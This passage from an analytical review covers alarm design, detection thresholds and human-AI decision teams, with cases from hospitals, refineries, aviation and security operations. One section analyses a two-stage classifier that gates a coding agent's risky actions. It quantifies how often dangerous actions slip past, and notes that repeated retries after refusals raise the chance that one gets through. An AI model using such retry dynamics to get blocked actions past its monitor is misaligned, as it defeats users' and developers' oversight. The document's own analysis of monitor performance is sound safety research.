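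Such a number helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the cases the detector rates at 70% contain a target. A detector can easily lose its calibration when it moves to a new setting. Suppose developers calibrated it where 1 case in 10 contained a target. A 50% rating then means that the evidence is nine times as common among targets as among non-targets. Where only 1 case in 1,000 contains a target, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of 0.9%. A display that still reads "50%" overstates the probability by a factor of more than 50, even though the sensor and software work as before.

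Even well-calibrated confidence may not improve decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that showing an AI model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it but did not make their joint decisions more accurate. They argued that people also need knowledge the model lacks, so they can correct its errors. The coloured ratings of ChatGPT's answers may have helped physicians because the ratings drew on other models.

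People's confidence is a poor guide to whether a display works. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), ten trainee radiologists read 112 mammography examinations, first alone and then with AI output that graded the level of suspicion. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their stated confidence in 19.2%, raising it more often than lowering it. With the AI, they identified 82.3% of the cases that experts considered suspicious, up from 72.0%. The reference was expert opinion rather than biopsy, so some of the gain may be agreement about how the images look. The trainees also read every case twice, and the second reading might have helped even without the AI.

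Spitzer and colleagues' experiment showed that step-by-step reasoning does not necessarily help people reject wrong advice. A fluent argument can persuade people to accept a wrong answer. An explanation is most useful when it directs the reader to something they can check, such as a shadow on the image.

### Sound and priority

How likely an alert is to be true is separate from how soon someone must act. An improbable collision can still leave only seconds to prevent it. Wiczorek and Manzey make this distinction when discussing Wickens and Colcombe's finding that a third alert level brought no benefit. The levels in that cockpit display reflected the distance between aircraft, so the result is weak evidence on whether grading alerts by likelihood helps.

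Ruskin and colleagues propose four priority levels for air traffic control alerts: immediate danger, a risk that will soon need action, information that may need action, and equipment faults. They would also show controllers the software's confidence level. They drew these ideas from 370 incident reports and interviews with former controllers, and have not shown that the scheme improves responses.

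Sounds can convey an alert's priority to someone who is looking elsewhere, if people can tell the sounds apart. In the American system for approaching and departing aircraft, the conflict alert and the alarm for an intruding aircraft have the same pitch, 1,600 hertz, and differ only in pulse length (60 versus 130 milliseconds). The low-altitude warning is much easier to recognise because it alternates between two pitches. For the most serious dangers, Ruskin and colleagues suggest a spoken message, which has shortened response times in other fields.

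Hospitals follow an international standard, IEC 60601-1-8, which assigns each alarm a high, medium or low priority according to how serious the harm could be and how soon it could occur. The number and rhythm of the sound pulses indicate the priority. The standard doesn't consider how likely the alarm is to be true when assigning priority, so a loose electrode that imitates a stopped heart sounds as urgent as a real cardiac arrest.

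An earlier version of the standard also included short melodies to indicate the kind of problem, but nurses and other listeners found them hard to learn and easy to confuse. Judy Edworthy and her colleagues developed replacements that resemble what they stand for, such as a heartbeat for circulation and a rattling pill bottle for drugs. Listeners identified these much more accurately, and a 2020 amendment added such sounds to the standard.

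Alarms are easier to recognize in a quiet laboratory than on a ward. Ruskin and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Edworthy in which people were worse at identifying and locating medical alarms when they had to read or do arithmetic while recorded intensive care noise played. They also cite research in which irrelevant sounds disrupted people's concentration and people did not get used to them. A clearer alarm may therefore help the nurse who needs it but still distract everyone else on the ward.

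### How firm is the evidence?

The double effect of location cues has the broadest support. Huegli and colleagues cite earlier studies in which misplaced marks reduced the benefit of computer aids for radiologists and made students miss most of the knives in simulated luggage. Together with the results from their own screeners and Warden's students, these studies show the effect in several tasks and in both novices and professionals, though its size varies a great deal.

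In several experiments, people responded more to alarms than to warnings, but most of these experiments came from one research group in Berlin, which used the same simulated plant and mostly students. The best number of stages remains unsettled. Zirk and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment by Shurtleff in which aids with four and eight stages outperformed a binary aid, with no difference among the graded versions. In their own experiment, three stages did not significantly outperform a binary detector with a low threshold. The evidence that a strict binary threshold is superior comes only from that experiment, which had about 15 people in each group and penalized misses and false alarms equally.

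Zhou's result for graded advice comes from six people and Matsumoto's eye-movement data from three, so either could easily change in a larger study. There is good evidence that people can tell what the new medical sounds mean, but recognition tests cannot show whether patients get help sooner.

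## How can the number of alerts be cut without losing the real ones?

Engineers can reduce the number of alerts by filtering a detector's output using other information, such as how long a reading lasted, what other sensors show or whether the machine is running. Any filter can also remove real alerts. Researchers usually report how many alerts a filter removed, but much less often report how many of those were real.

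### What each filter removes and risks

The simplest filter is a short delay. A monitor with a ten-second delay sounds only if the reading stays beyond its limit for ten seconds, so a cough no longer sets it off. Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow estimated in 2009, from observations in an intensive care unit, that a 14-second delay would remove half of the alarms that staff ignored or that led to nothing useful, and that a 19-second delay would remove two thirds. The delay makes every real alert late and causes the monitor to miss real events that end before the delay does. It does little to reduce false alarms from a detached electrode, because that fault outlasts the delay.

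Some alarms repeat because a reading hovers around its limit. Stanton, Harrison and colleagues note in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* that operators tend to acknowledge these alarms before finding out where they come from, and a dangerous condition can then develop. A gap between the on and off thresholds, called hysteresis, stops the repetition. If a tank's alarm starts at 80% full and stops at 75%, a level that wavers between 79% and 81% gives one long alarm instead of dozens. But the alarm also stays on when the level drops to a safe 76%, so the operator gets no new alert if the level rises again.

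Setting alert limits individually for each patient or machine removes nuisance alerts in cases where the normal range is unusual, such as a patient with chronic lung disease whose blood oxygen is always low. But if the nurse sets the limit too low, the monitor can miss a real decline. The limit can also endanger the next patient in the bed if nobody resets it.

Combining sensors can reduce both misses and false alarms. Suppose each sensor catches 90% of targets, flags 5% of non-targets, and errs independently of the others.

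| Rule for issuing an alert | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 90% | 5% |
| Either of two sensors | 99% | 9.8% |
| Both of two sensors | 81% | 0.25% |
| At least two of three sensors | 97% | 0.7% |

Combining real sensors helps less than this when the same cause disturbs all of them. For example, a restless patient's movements can disrupt both the heart trace and the oxygen reading.

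One fault can also produce many correct alerts. A failed pump may cause low flow, low pressure and high temperature, and software can group the three alarms under their common cause. The operator then has less to read but depends on the software's diagnosis. If a second fault also raises the temperature, the grouping may hide that fault.

Suppression turns an alert off under stated conditions. A low-flow alarm is useless while a pump is deliberately off, so a rule might allow it only after the pump has run for ten seconds. If the conditions are too broad, they also block real alerts. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 hit a hill while approaching Guam's airport. According to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, 228 of the 254 people on board died. The airport's radar system could warn controllers when an aircraft was too low, but staff had deliberately restricted the warning because it gave so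 many nuisance alerts. *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) records that settings prepared in March 1993 left the warning working only in a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. That ring is less than 4% of the area within 55 nautical miles, and it excludes the final approach, where a low aircraft has the least time to recover.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the crash mainly on the captain's conduct of the approach and the crew's failure to check it. It listed the inhibited warning and the FAA's poor management of the system as contributing factors. The warning could have helped only if a controller had noticed it and radioed the crew in time. Still, staff could have looked for the places and flight paths that caused the nuisance alerts and suppressed alerts only for those. If the inhibition had had an expiry date, somebody would also have had to reconsider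 it.

### Alarm floods in refineries and power stations

Filters designed for quiet periods may not be enough in an emergency, when one disturbance spreads through a plant. On 24 July 1994, a lightning strike disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve stayed shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up behind it. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire* reports that a corroded pipe gave way and released about 20 tonnes of vapour and liquid. The explosion injured 26 people, and the refinery cost about £48 million to rebuild.

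*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the British safety regulator HSE, states that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also lists screens that gave no overview of the process, poor maintenance, an unassessed modification and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, so fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion.

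The accident helped persuade the industry to set limits on alarm rates. The best known are in EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999 by a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard from 2009. The international standard IEC 62682 largely follows ISA-18.2. The usual targets for one operator are:

| Situation | Target |
|---|---|
| Normal running, probably acceptable | About 1 alarm per 10 minutes (150 a day) |
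| Normal running, most that is manageable | About 2 per 10 minutes (300 a day) |
| After a disturbance | No more than 10 in the first 10 minutes |
| Share of time with more than 10 alarms per 10 minutes | Below 1% |

The rate at Milford Haven was about 25 times the target for a disturbance.

The standards also prescribe a review called rationalisation, in which a team records what causes each alarm, what will happen if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how much time there is to do it. A message that requires no action from the operator should not be an alarm. The team then sets a priority and a limit for each remaining alarm, and the plant monitors the alarm rate, controls later changes and audits the system. *Milford Haven incident summary 24 Jul 94*, from Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), draws similar lessons, including the need to document responses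 and cap the total number of alarms.

Such a review can remove many alarms. Stanton and colleagues cite a 1983 study in which operators acted on only 7% of alarms. Yet they doubt that removing alarms always helps, because operators can use even alarms that require no action to follow how a disturbance is developing. In a 1989 study by Sanquist and Fujita, an advanced alarm display cut the number of alarms by 80%, but operators took more control actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control. The new display also coded alarms by colour, so the delay may not have been due to the smaller number of alarms.

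Stanton and colleagues then tested whether the pace of alarms matters more than the share that are relevant. Forty-five people sorted messages from a real power plant into four kinds of target and a non-target category, and compared rotated shapes when they had time. Messages arrived every one, four or eight seconds, and 2%, 6% or 10% of them were targets. People detected targets less well when messages arrived every second than at the two slower rates, and there was no significant difference between the slower rates. The share of targets made no significant difference.

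When a plant deletes irrelevant alarms, the remaining alarms arrive more slowly and a larger share of them are relevant. The experiment suggests that the benefit comes from the slower pace, and that slowing alarms further doesn't help once people can keep up. But each combination of pace and share had only five participants, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the share. The range of shares was also narrow, with at most 10% of messages relevant. Participants also had to classify every message, so they could not learn to ignore messages as a nurse or guard can.

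### Trials in hospitals

Hospitals have tried most of the same remedies. *Interventions to address alarm fatigue of critical care nurses* (Stirner, Rester and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies from intensive care units. In 11 of them, staff set alarm limits for individual patients. Other measures included replacing electrodes at the start of each shift, training nurses and sending alarms to handheld devices, and many studies combined several measures. Afterwards, alarms had fallen in most of the studies but risen in three.

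The effect on nurses is less clear. Stirner and colleagues write that 12 of the 17 studies reported less alarm fatigue, but the reduction was statistically significant in only three. Only eight studies measured fatigue directly, so at least four of the 12 must have found a reduction in something else, such as noise or the number of alarms. In one of the 12, a 2016 study by Sowan and colleagues, new default limits and a training session cut alarms from about 88 to 59 per patient per day, but the paper's title describes these changes as "insufficient to improve alarm fatigue".

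Whalen and colleagues reported in 2014 that audible alarms on a heart ward at Boston Medical Center fell by 89%, from about 12,500 to 1,400 a day, after staff widened the heart-rate limits and stopped using warnings that switched themselves off before anyone responded.

None of these counts shows whether patients were safer. Stirner and colleagues classify the outcomes of all 17 studies as either alarm fatigue or its causes, and call for more research on patient outcomes. Only one study was a randomised trial, and it tested training. Alarms that call for treatment are so rare that a short trial on one ward would probably record no deaths from missed alarms even if the new limits were unsafe.

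### Detectors in series

A cascade puts two detectors in series, so that the second examines only the cases that the first has flagged. Write H₁ and F₁ for the first detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate. Let H₂ and F₂ be the second detector's rates among the cases it receives. A target produces a final alert only if both detectors flag it, and the same is true of a non-target, so

H = H₁ × H₂ and F = F₁ × F₂

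In the running example, the detector catches 90 of 100 targets and raises 4,280 false alarms in 100,000 cases. If the system alerts only when an equally good second detector, with independent errors, also flags the case, it catches 81 targets and raises about 185 false alarms. The PPV rises from 2% to 30%. Raising the first detector's threshold until it caught only 81 targets would still leave about 1,690 false alarms. The cascade does better because the second detector adds evidence.

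Cazares adds a more expensive second scanner to her hypothetical cargo example. It checks the 90 threats and 500 harmless items that the first scanner flagged, and flags 88 of the threats and 25 of the harmless items, so the PPV rises from 15% to 78%. The cascade misses 12 threats, 10 of them because the first scanner did not flag them. A better second scanner could not recover those 10, because it checks only what the first one flags.

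The formula fails when a designer takes H₂ and F₂ from tests on ordinary cases, because the second detector receives only cases that the first has flagged. If both scanners flag the same harmless items, such as dense blocks of cheese, the second will clear few of the first one's false alarms. If it wrongly flagged half of them instead of 5%, 250 false alarms would remain and the PPV would be only 26%. An exact copy of the first detector would flag everything it received, so adding it would change nothing.

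Shared blind spots do more harm when the second detector checks what the first has cleared, because it may miss the same targets. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave the same security alerts to five AI systems that used one underlying model in different ways. All five missed the same 26 of 225 attack alerts. Given their individual miss rates, all five would have missed only about nine of the same alerts if their errors had been independent.

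### Claude Code's permission classifier

Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software, can delete files or send data to the wrong place while trying to help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a two-stage check of the agent's riskier actions before they run, which replaces asking the user to approve each one. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same input before deciding.

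| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real dangerous actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Dividing the combined rates for both stages by the first stage's rates gives the second stage's own performance. Its false-alarm rate is 0.4/8.5, or about 5%, so it releases about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage blocked. Its hit rate on the real dangerous actions is 83/93.4, or about 89%, so it also releases about 11% of those the first stage caught.

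Because both stages read the same user messages and commands, their errors are unlikely to be independent. The second stage still helps because reasoning can extract more from the same evidence. Under the normal model, tightening the first stage alone until its false-alarm rate fell to 0.4% would reduce its hit rate to about 59%, compared with 83% for the cascade. But the second stage has no better information than the first about what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the dangerous action but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

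The 17% is imprecise because it is about 9 of only 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It may also be too low. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the second stage prevents about 810 false alarms and lets through about one more dangerous action. The second stage is therefore worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. Anthropic makes false alarms less disruptive by returning the refusal to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another way to do the task. A false alarm then leads to one retry instead of interrupting a programmer, which strengthens the case for blocking more actions.

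Retries cause little disruption only while they are few. The agent stops and asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. With the first stage alone, 200 harmless actions would lead to roughly 17 refusals, close to the session limit, whereas both stages together would lead to roughly one. The limit also matters for safety, because each retry gives a dangerous action another chance to get through. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed 43% of the time.

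### AI triage of security alerts

Security teams also use AI to investigate alerts from other software and close those that look harmless. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 studies of such methods. Only nine used real operational data or a working deployment, and the reviewers had co-written four of those. Most of the other 78 used public benchmarks. One of the nine tested DeepCASE, a 2022 system that groups similar sequences of events so that an analyst can judge a whole group at once. It cut analysts' workload by about 90%.

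Newer results for large language models vary greatly with the test. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an AI agent made no mistakes, but the test had only six synthetic alerts. In larger tests, *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) evaluated GPT-5 on selected alerts, and Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated the computers and staff of a large technology company.

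| System | Test | False alerts reaching analysts | Attacks lost in triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* | 100 alerts, half of them real | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 alerts |
| Best of five simple designs, Tsegai and colleagues | 1,247 alerts replayed from a four-day scenario | About 1 of 1,022 | 91 of 225 alerts |
| Redesigned system, Tsegai and colleagues | The same alerts | About 12 of 1,022 | 7 of 225 alerts |
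| Gemini 4 judging every alert, Canale | Two simulated days | 3.3 a day, down from 32.7 | 12 of 39 attacks |
| Gemini 4 with limited authority, Canale | Three simulations of two days | 5.8 a day, down from 17.8 | 0 of 127 attacks |

GPT-5 classified all 50 false alerts correctly, but a sample that small cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent. Ndichu and colleagues cite a large security centre where only about 1 alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack. At that base rate, even a 1% false-alarm rate would leave analysts with about 100 false alerts for each real one.

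Tsegai and colleagues found that their five simple designs often treated an empty search as evidence of safety. One dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when they returned something. In the redesigned system, one agent gathers evidence and gives a verdict, another challenges that verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent can order more searches and needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on.

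The improvement is large, but the researchers designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts. The test was also easier than it looks, because two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that forwarded every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed five attack alerts, fewer than the redesigned system missed, and raised no false alarms. Harmless activity on real websites also triggers such alerts, so this filter would do far worse elsewhere, and the AI system might too.

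Canale reduced the losses by limiting in advance which alerts the model could close. Fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close others only when its stated confidence was high. Of the 127 attacks the detectors found, 102 would have reached analysts whatever the model's output. This version also had better detectors and rules, so the limits on the model do not explain the whole improvement. In three new simulations, the model lost four attacks.

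Even in the runs where no attack was lost, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of one. Each of those attacks had set off another alert that stayed open. Merging all the alerts from one attack would have shortened the analysts' queue, but a single wrong decision could then have hidden the whole attack.

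## Do a person and a detector together beat the better of the two?

A person and a detector together usually do not beat the better of the two. Averaged over many experiments, the pair performs better than the person alone, but worse than whichever of the two is better alone. In theory the pair should beat both, because two imperfect readings of a case contain more information than one. Much of the loss comes from how people combine the machine's reading with their own.

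### The best possible pair

Suppose a person has a d′ of 1.5, a detector has a d′ of 2.0, and their errors are independent. Each gives the strength of the evidence as a number, in standard deviations of its own noise. Multiplying these numbers by weights w₁ and w₂ and adding them gives a combined score. On average, targets then score w₁d′₁ + w₂d′₂ higher than non-targets, and the scores have a standard deviation of √(w₁² + w₂²). Dividing the first by the second gives the pair's d′, which is highest when each weight is proportional to that partner's own d′:

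d′ of the pair = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

Here the pair's d′ is √(1.5² + 2²), or 2.5. If half the cases contain a target and both errors are equally bad, the person alone would be right 77% of the time, the detector 84% and the pair 89%. The airport machine and its inspectors have d′ values of about 2.6 and 3.0. Together they could reach almost 4, which is enough to catch 99% of the contraband with a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

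Correlated errors shrink the gain. If ρ is the correlation between the two partners' noise, the best possible result is

d′ of the pair = √[(d′₁² + d′₂² − 2ρd′₁d′₂) / (1 − ρ²)]

In the example, a correlation of 0.25 between the person's and the detector's errors lowers the pair's d′ from 2.5 to 2.25, and a correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 2.08. At 0.75 it is 2.0, so the person adds nothing to the detector. A radiologist and a program that read the same blurred X-ray will often make the same mistakes, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

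### How close do people come?

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared real teams with seven rules for combining two judgements. The middle column below applies each rule to the example, assuming independent errors and neutral thresholds. The last column shows how far the real teams' d′ fell short of each rule's prediction for them.

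| Rule | d′ in the example | Shortfall of real teams |
|---|---|---|
| Add both strengths of evidence, weighted by d′ | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| Add them with equal weights | 2.47 | 0.92 |
| Person shifts own threshold by the ideal amount after each yes or no | 2.27 | 0.69 |
| Report a target if either partner does | 2.19 | 0.46 |
| Always follow the more accurate partner | 2.00 | 0.29 |
| In a disagreement, follow the detector as often as it is right overall | 1.91 | 0.11 |
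| In a disagreement, toss a coin | 1.74 | None (teams did 0.27 better) |

Each of 113 people, mostly young adults, teamed with a simulated aid. They judged whether images of orange and blue dots contained more orange or more blue, when the true split was about 52 to 48. The aid had a d′ of 3 and was right 93% of the time, and the researchers told participants so. A random-number generator produced the aid's errors, so they were independent of the participants' errors, which gave the teams an unusually good chance to gain from working together.

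The reported differences imply that people had a d′ of a little over 2 alone and about 2.7 with the aid. The ideal was about 3.7. Most of them would have done better by copying every answer the aid gave. In two of the three experiments, the aid also showed how strong its evidence was, but people gained no more from it than when it gave only an answer. They could have followed the aid when its evidence was strong and relied on their own eyes when it was weak.

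Bartlett and McCarley doubt that people followed the rule that came closest to their results. More plausibly, people required less evidence for orange when the aid indicated orange, and more when it indicated blue, but moved their thresholds only about half as far as they should have. People who give a good machine too little weight on average can still make errors by following it, as the experiments on automation bias showed, because they often cannot tell which of its answers to doubt.

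The same shortfall appeared in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* and in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024). *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that pairs of people were substantially more efficient than people paired with an aid, so the problem isn't simply that people combine judgements badly.

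In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) varied the aid's reliability. Aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved performance, but one that was right 60% of the time did not. Yet people came close to the ideal with the 60% aid and fell far short of it with the 96% aid. This is because, by the formula, if the person has a d′ of 2, a 60% aid can raise the pair's d′ only to about 2.06, so a person who ignores it loses almost nothing. A 96% aid could raise it to about 4, so a person who gives that aid too little weight loses much of the possible gain.

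### What the meta-analyses found

Bartlett and McCarley used simple images and an artificial aid, whereas *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on tasks from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

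The result depended heavily on which partner was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both partners by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 below it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments on two tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
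| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In the review task, the people also had almost nothing to add to the AI's judgment. If the task had equal numbers of real and fake reviews, the people's 55% correct corresponds to a d′ of about 0.25 and the AI's 73% to about 1.2. Even if their errors were independent and their judgments were combined perfectly, the result would have been right only about 73.4% of the time. Nearly any influence the people had on the answer was therefore likely to make it worse.

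The result also depended on the type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as a reviewer of alerts does, the combination did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did 0.19 standard deviations better. That advantage could be due to chance, because only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creating something, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

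The average loss is a poor guide to any particular system because results varied enormously between experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022–23. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination when the partners perform about equally well, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck.

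A newer analysis also found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better partner by 0.35, or by 0.20 when the researchers left out unusual results. Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so we cannot tell from most of them whether the person was needed.

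Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis, people who received them showed a larger improvement over working alone. Results were also better, relative to both people alone and the better partner, in experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task. These comparisons do not establish cause, because experiments that divided the work also differed in other ways. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, and they included only peer-reviewed papers, which often test models that newer ones have surpassed. If AI is now the better partner in more tasks, the earlier results suggest that more combinations will perform worse than AI alone.

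### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better machine

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) investigated how professionals lose the benefit of good advice. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 patients. With each X-ray, the radiologist saw an AI program's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Five experienced chest specialists supplied the reference diagnoses, so "accuracy" here means agreement with their opinion rather than with proven disease.

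The 2019 AI program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The area under its ROC curve was 0.85, and ideally combining its output with the radiologists' own judgement would have raised this to 0.88. Under the normal model, these areas correspond to d′ values of about 1.5 and 1.7, so even perfect use of both would have brought only a modest gain.

With the AI's help, the radiologists moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's and took about 4% longer per patient, but on average they agreed with the specialists no more than before. The help improved their estimates when the AI confidently predicted that a disease was absent and worsened them when its prediction was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI was not given, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

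Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update probabilities. In simplified form:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (log likelihood ratio of the AI's reading) + d × (log odds from own reading)

An ideal reader would set both b and d to 1, and would count only what the AI's reading adds to their own. The radiologists behaved as if b were 0.26 and d were 0.88, so they gave the AI too little weight. That error alone can't explain why some estimates got worse, because an estimate that moves too little in the right direction still improves. The radiologists also wrongly treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same image.

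To see how the second error does harm, suppose 10% of patients have a disease. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%, and the AI, responding to the same shadow, estimates 30%. The AI has added no new reason for concern, so the radiologist should stay near 40% or go a little lower. But 30% is well above the usual 10%, so a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence, using the weights above, would raise the estimate to about 50%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that treating the AI as independent would move the radiologist in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings, and they found that AI help made radiologists less accurate in those readings.

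Results also varied widely around the average, and 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. The researchers did not test whether longer training would correct the two errors.

### AI alone against doctors with AI

Several medical studies now compare a person and a machine working together with each working alone, which most experiments do not do. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those who could use a language model and 74% for those who could not. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the unaided group.

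In a larger study with a newer model, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025) asked 101 American generalist physicians to write treatment plans for cases that doctors had originally sent to specialists. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but they still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. The physicians who used the model exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it and often left out good recommendations it had made.

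Wu and colleagues calculate that, with those recommendations, the plans would have beaten both the physicians and the AI. This is an upper limit, because experts had already judged the added advice to be good, while a physician has to pick it out from the bad. Still, it shows that the physicians and the AI contributed different things. Writing a plan is also a broader task than detection, although the most common severe errors by AI systems were omissions, which resemble misses.

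For detection itself, *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* reports that AI alone outperformed readers both with and without its help. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested three radiologists on X-rays of children who might have a folded bowel, an emergency that can cut off the blood supply:

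| Reader | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 49.7% | 22.9% | 0.7 |
| Radiologists with AI | 47.6% | 7.0% | 1.4 |
| AI alone | 81.7% | 18.3% | 1.8 |

The AI made the radiologists much better at telling sick children from healthy ones, but they used the improvement entirely to avoid false alarms and still caught only 48% of the cases. Their stricter threshold explains part of the gap between them and the AI, but under the normal model, the AI would still have caught about 63% of the cases with its threshold raised to give the same 7% false-alarm rate.

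The review *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* found that AI alone was not consistently better than experienced radiologists, especially on subtle or complex fractures, but that readers with AI missed fewer fractures than readers without it. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of clinicians using language models and found that the combination did not consistently beat the model alone.

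### When is a person worth adding?

A person with the final say changes the result only by overriding the detector. In a yes-or-no decision, one of the two must be right whenever they disagree. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the person improves the result only when more than half of the overrides are correct. This is most likely when the person is at least as accurate as the detector or has information it lacks, as the radiologists did when they saw a patient's history. It is least likely when a less accurate person looks at the same evidence as the detector.

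When a miss is far worse than a false alarm, the test is much harder to pass for someone who reviews alerts about rare targets. The detector described earlier gives 90 true alerts and 4,280 false ones. Suppose a reviewer dismisses every false alarm but also 5 of the true alerts. The reviewer is right about 99.9% of the alerts. But if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the 5 misses do as much harm as 5,000 false alarms, and the reviewer prevents only 4,280. The organisation would do better to act on every alert. If a miss were only 100 times as bad, the 5 misses would do as much harm as 500 false alarms, and the reviewer would be well worth having.

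The pair's performance also depends on what the person is allowed to change. A reviewer who can only dismiss alerts works like the second detector in a cascade and can only lower the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, while someone who searches the cases that the detector passed can only raise them. In the example with d′ values of 1.5 and 2.0, the detector alone catches 84% of targets with a false-alarm rate of 16%. If both partners must report a target, the hit rate falls to 65% and the false-alarm rate to 4%. If a report from either is enough, the rates rise to 96% and 35%.

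An organisation may have good reasons to keep a person even when the detector is more accurate. The prostate study lists ethical concerns, regulation and a lack of evidence from trials in live practice as obstacles to using AI alone. A new kind of bomb or a faulty scanner could remove the detector's advantage, and a person who still examines some cases independently might notice. Somebody must also treat the patient or search the bag, and explain the decision to the person affected. A person can do these jobs without being able to overrule the detector in every case.

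## Which cases should go to the machine, which to a person, and in what order?

A person and a machine can share the work of judging cases in several ways. The machine can filter cases first, so that a person sees only those it flags. The person can judge each case first and then see the machine's answer. Both can judge independently, with disagreements going to someone else. Or the machine can decide the clear cases and leave the rest to a person, an arrangement engineers call deferral. These arrangements reduce different errors and take very different amounts of people's time.

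Suppose a person and a machine each catch 90% of targets, flag 5% of harmless cases and err independently, and that 100 of 10,000 cases contain a target. When the person judges first and the machine then flags a case they had cleared, assume they change their mind about half of the targets and a tenth of the harmless cases. Under deferral, assume the machine clears the cases with the least evidence of a target, which include 1% of all targets, and issues an alert by itself on the cases with the most evidence, which include 0.1% of all harmless cases.

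| Arrangement | Targets caught | False alarms | Cases people examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 90 | 495 | 10,000 |
| Machine filters, person confirms | 81 | 25 | 585 |
| Person judges first, then sees any alert | 94 or 95 | 542 | 10,000, and 479 of them twice |
| Both judge, another person settles disagreements | 97 | 72 | 10,000, and 959 of them twice |
| Machine decides clear cases, person the rest | 93 | 145 | 2,760 |

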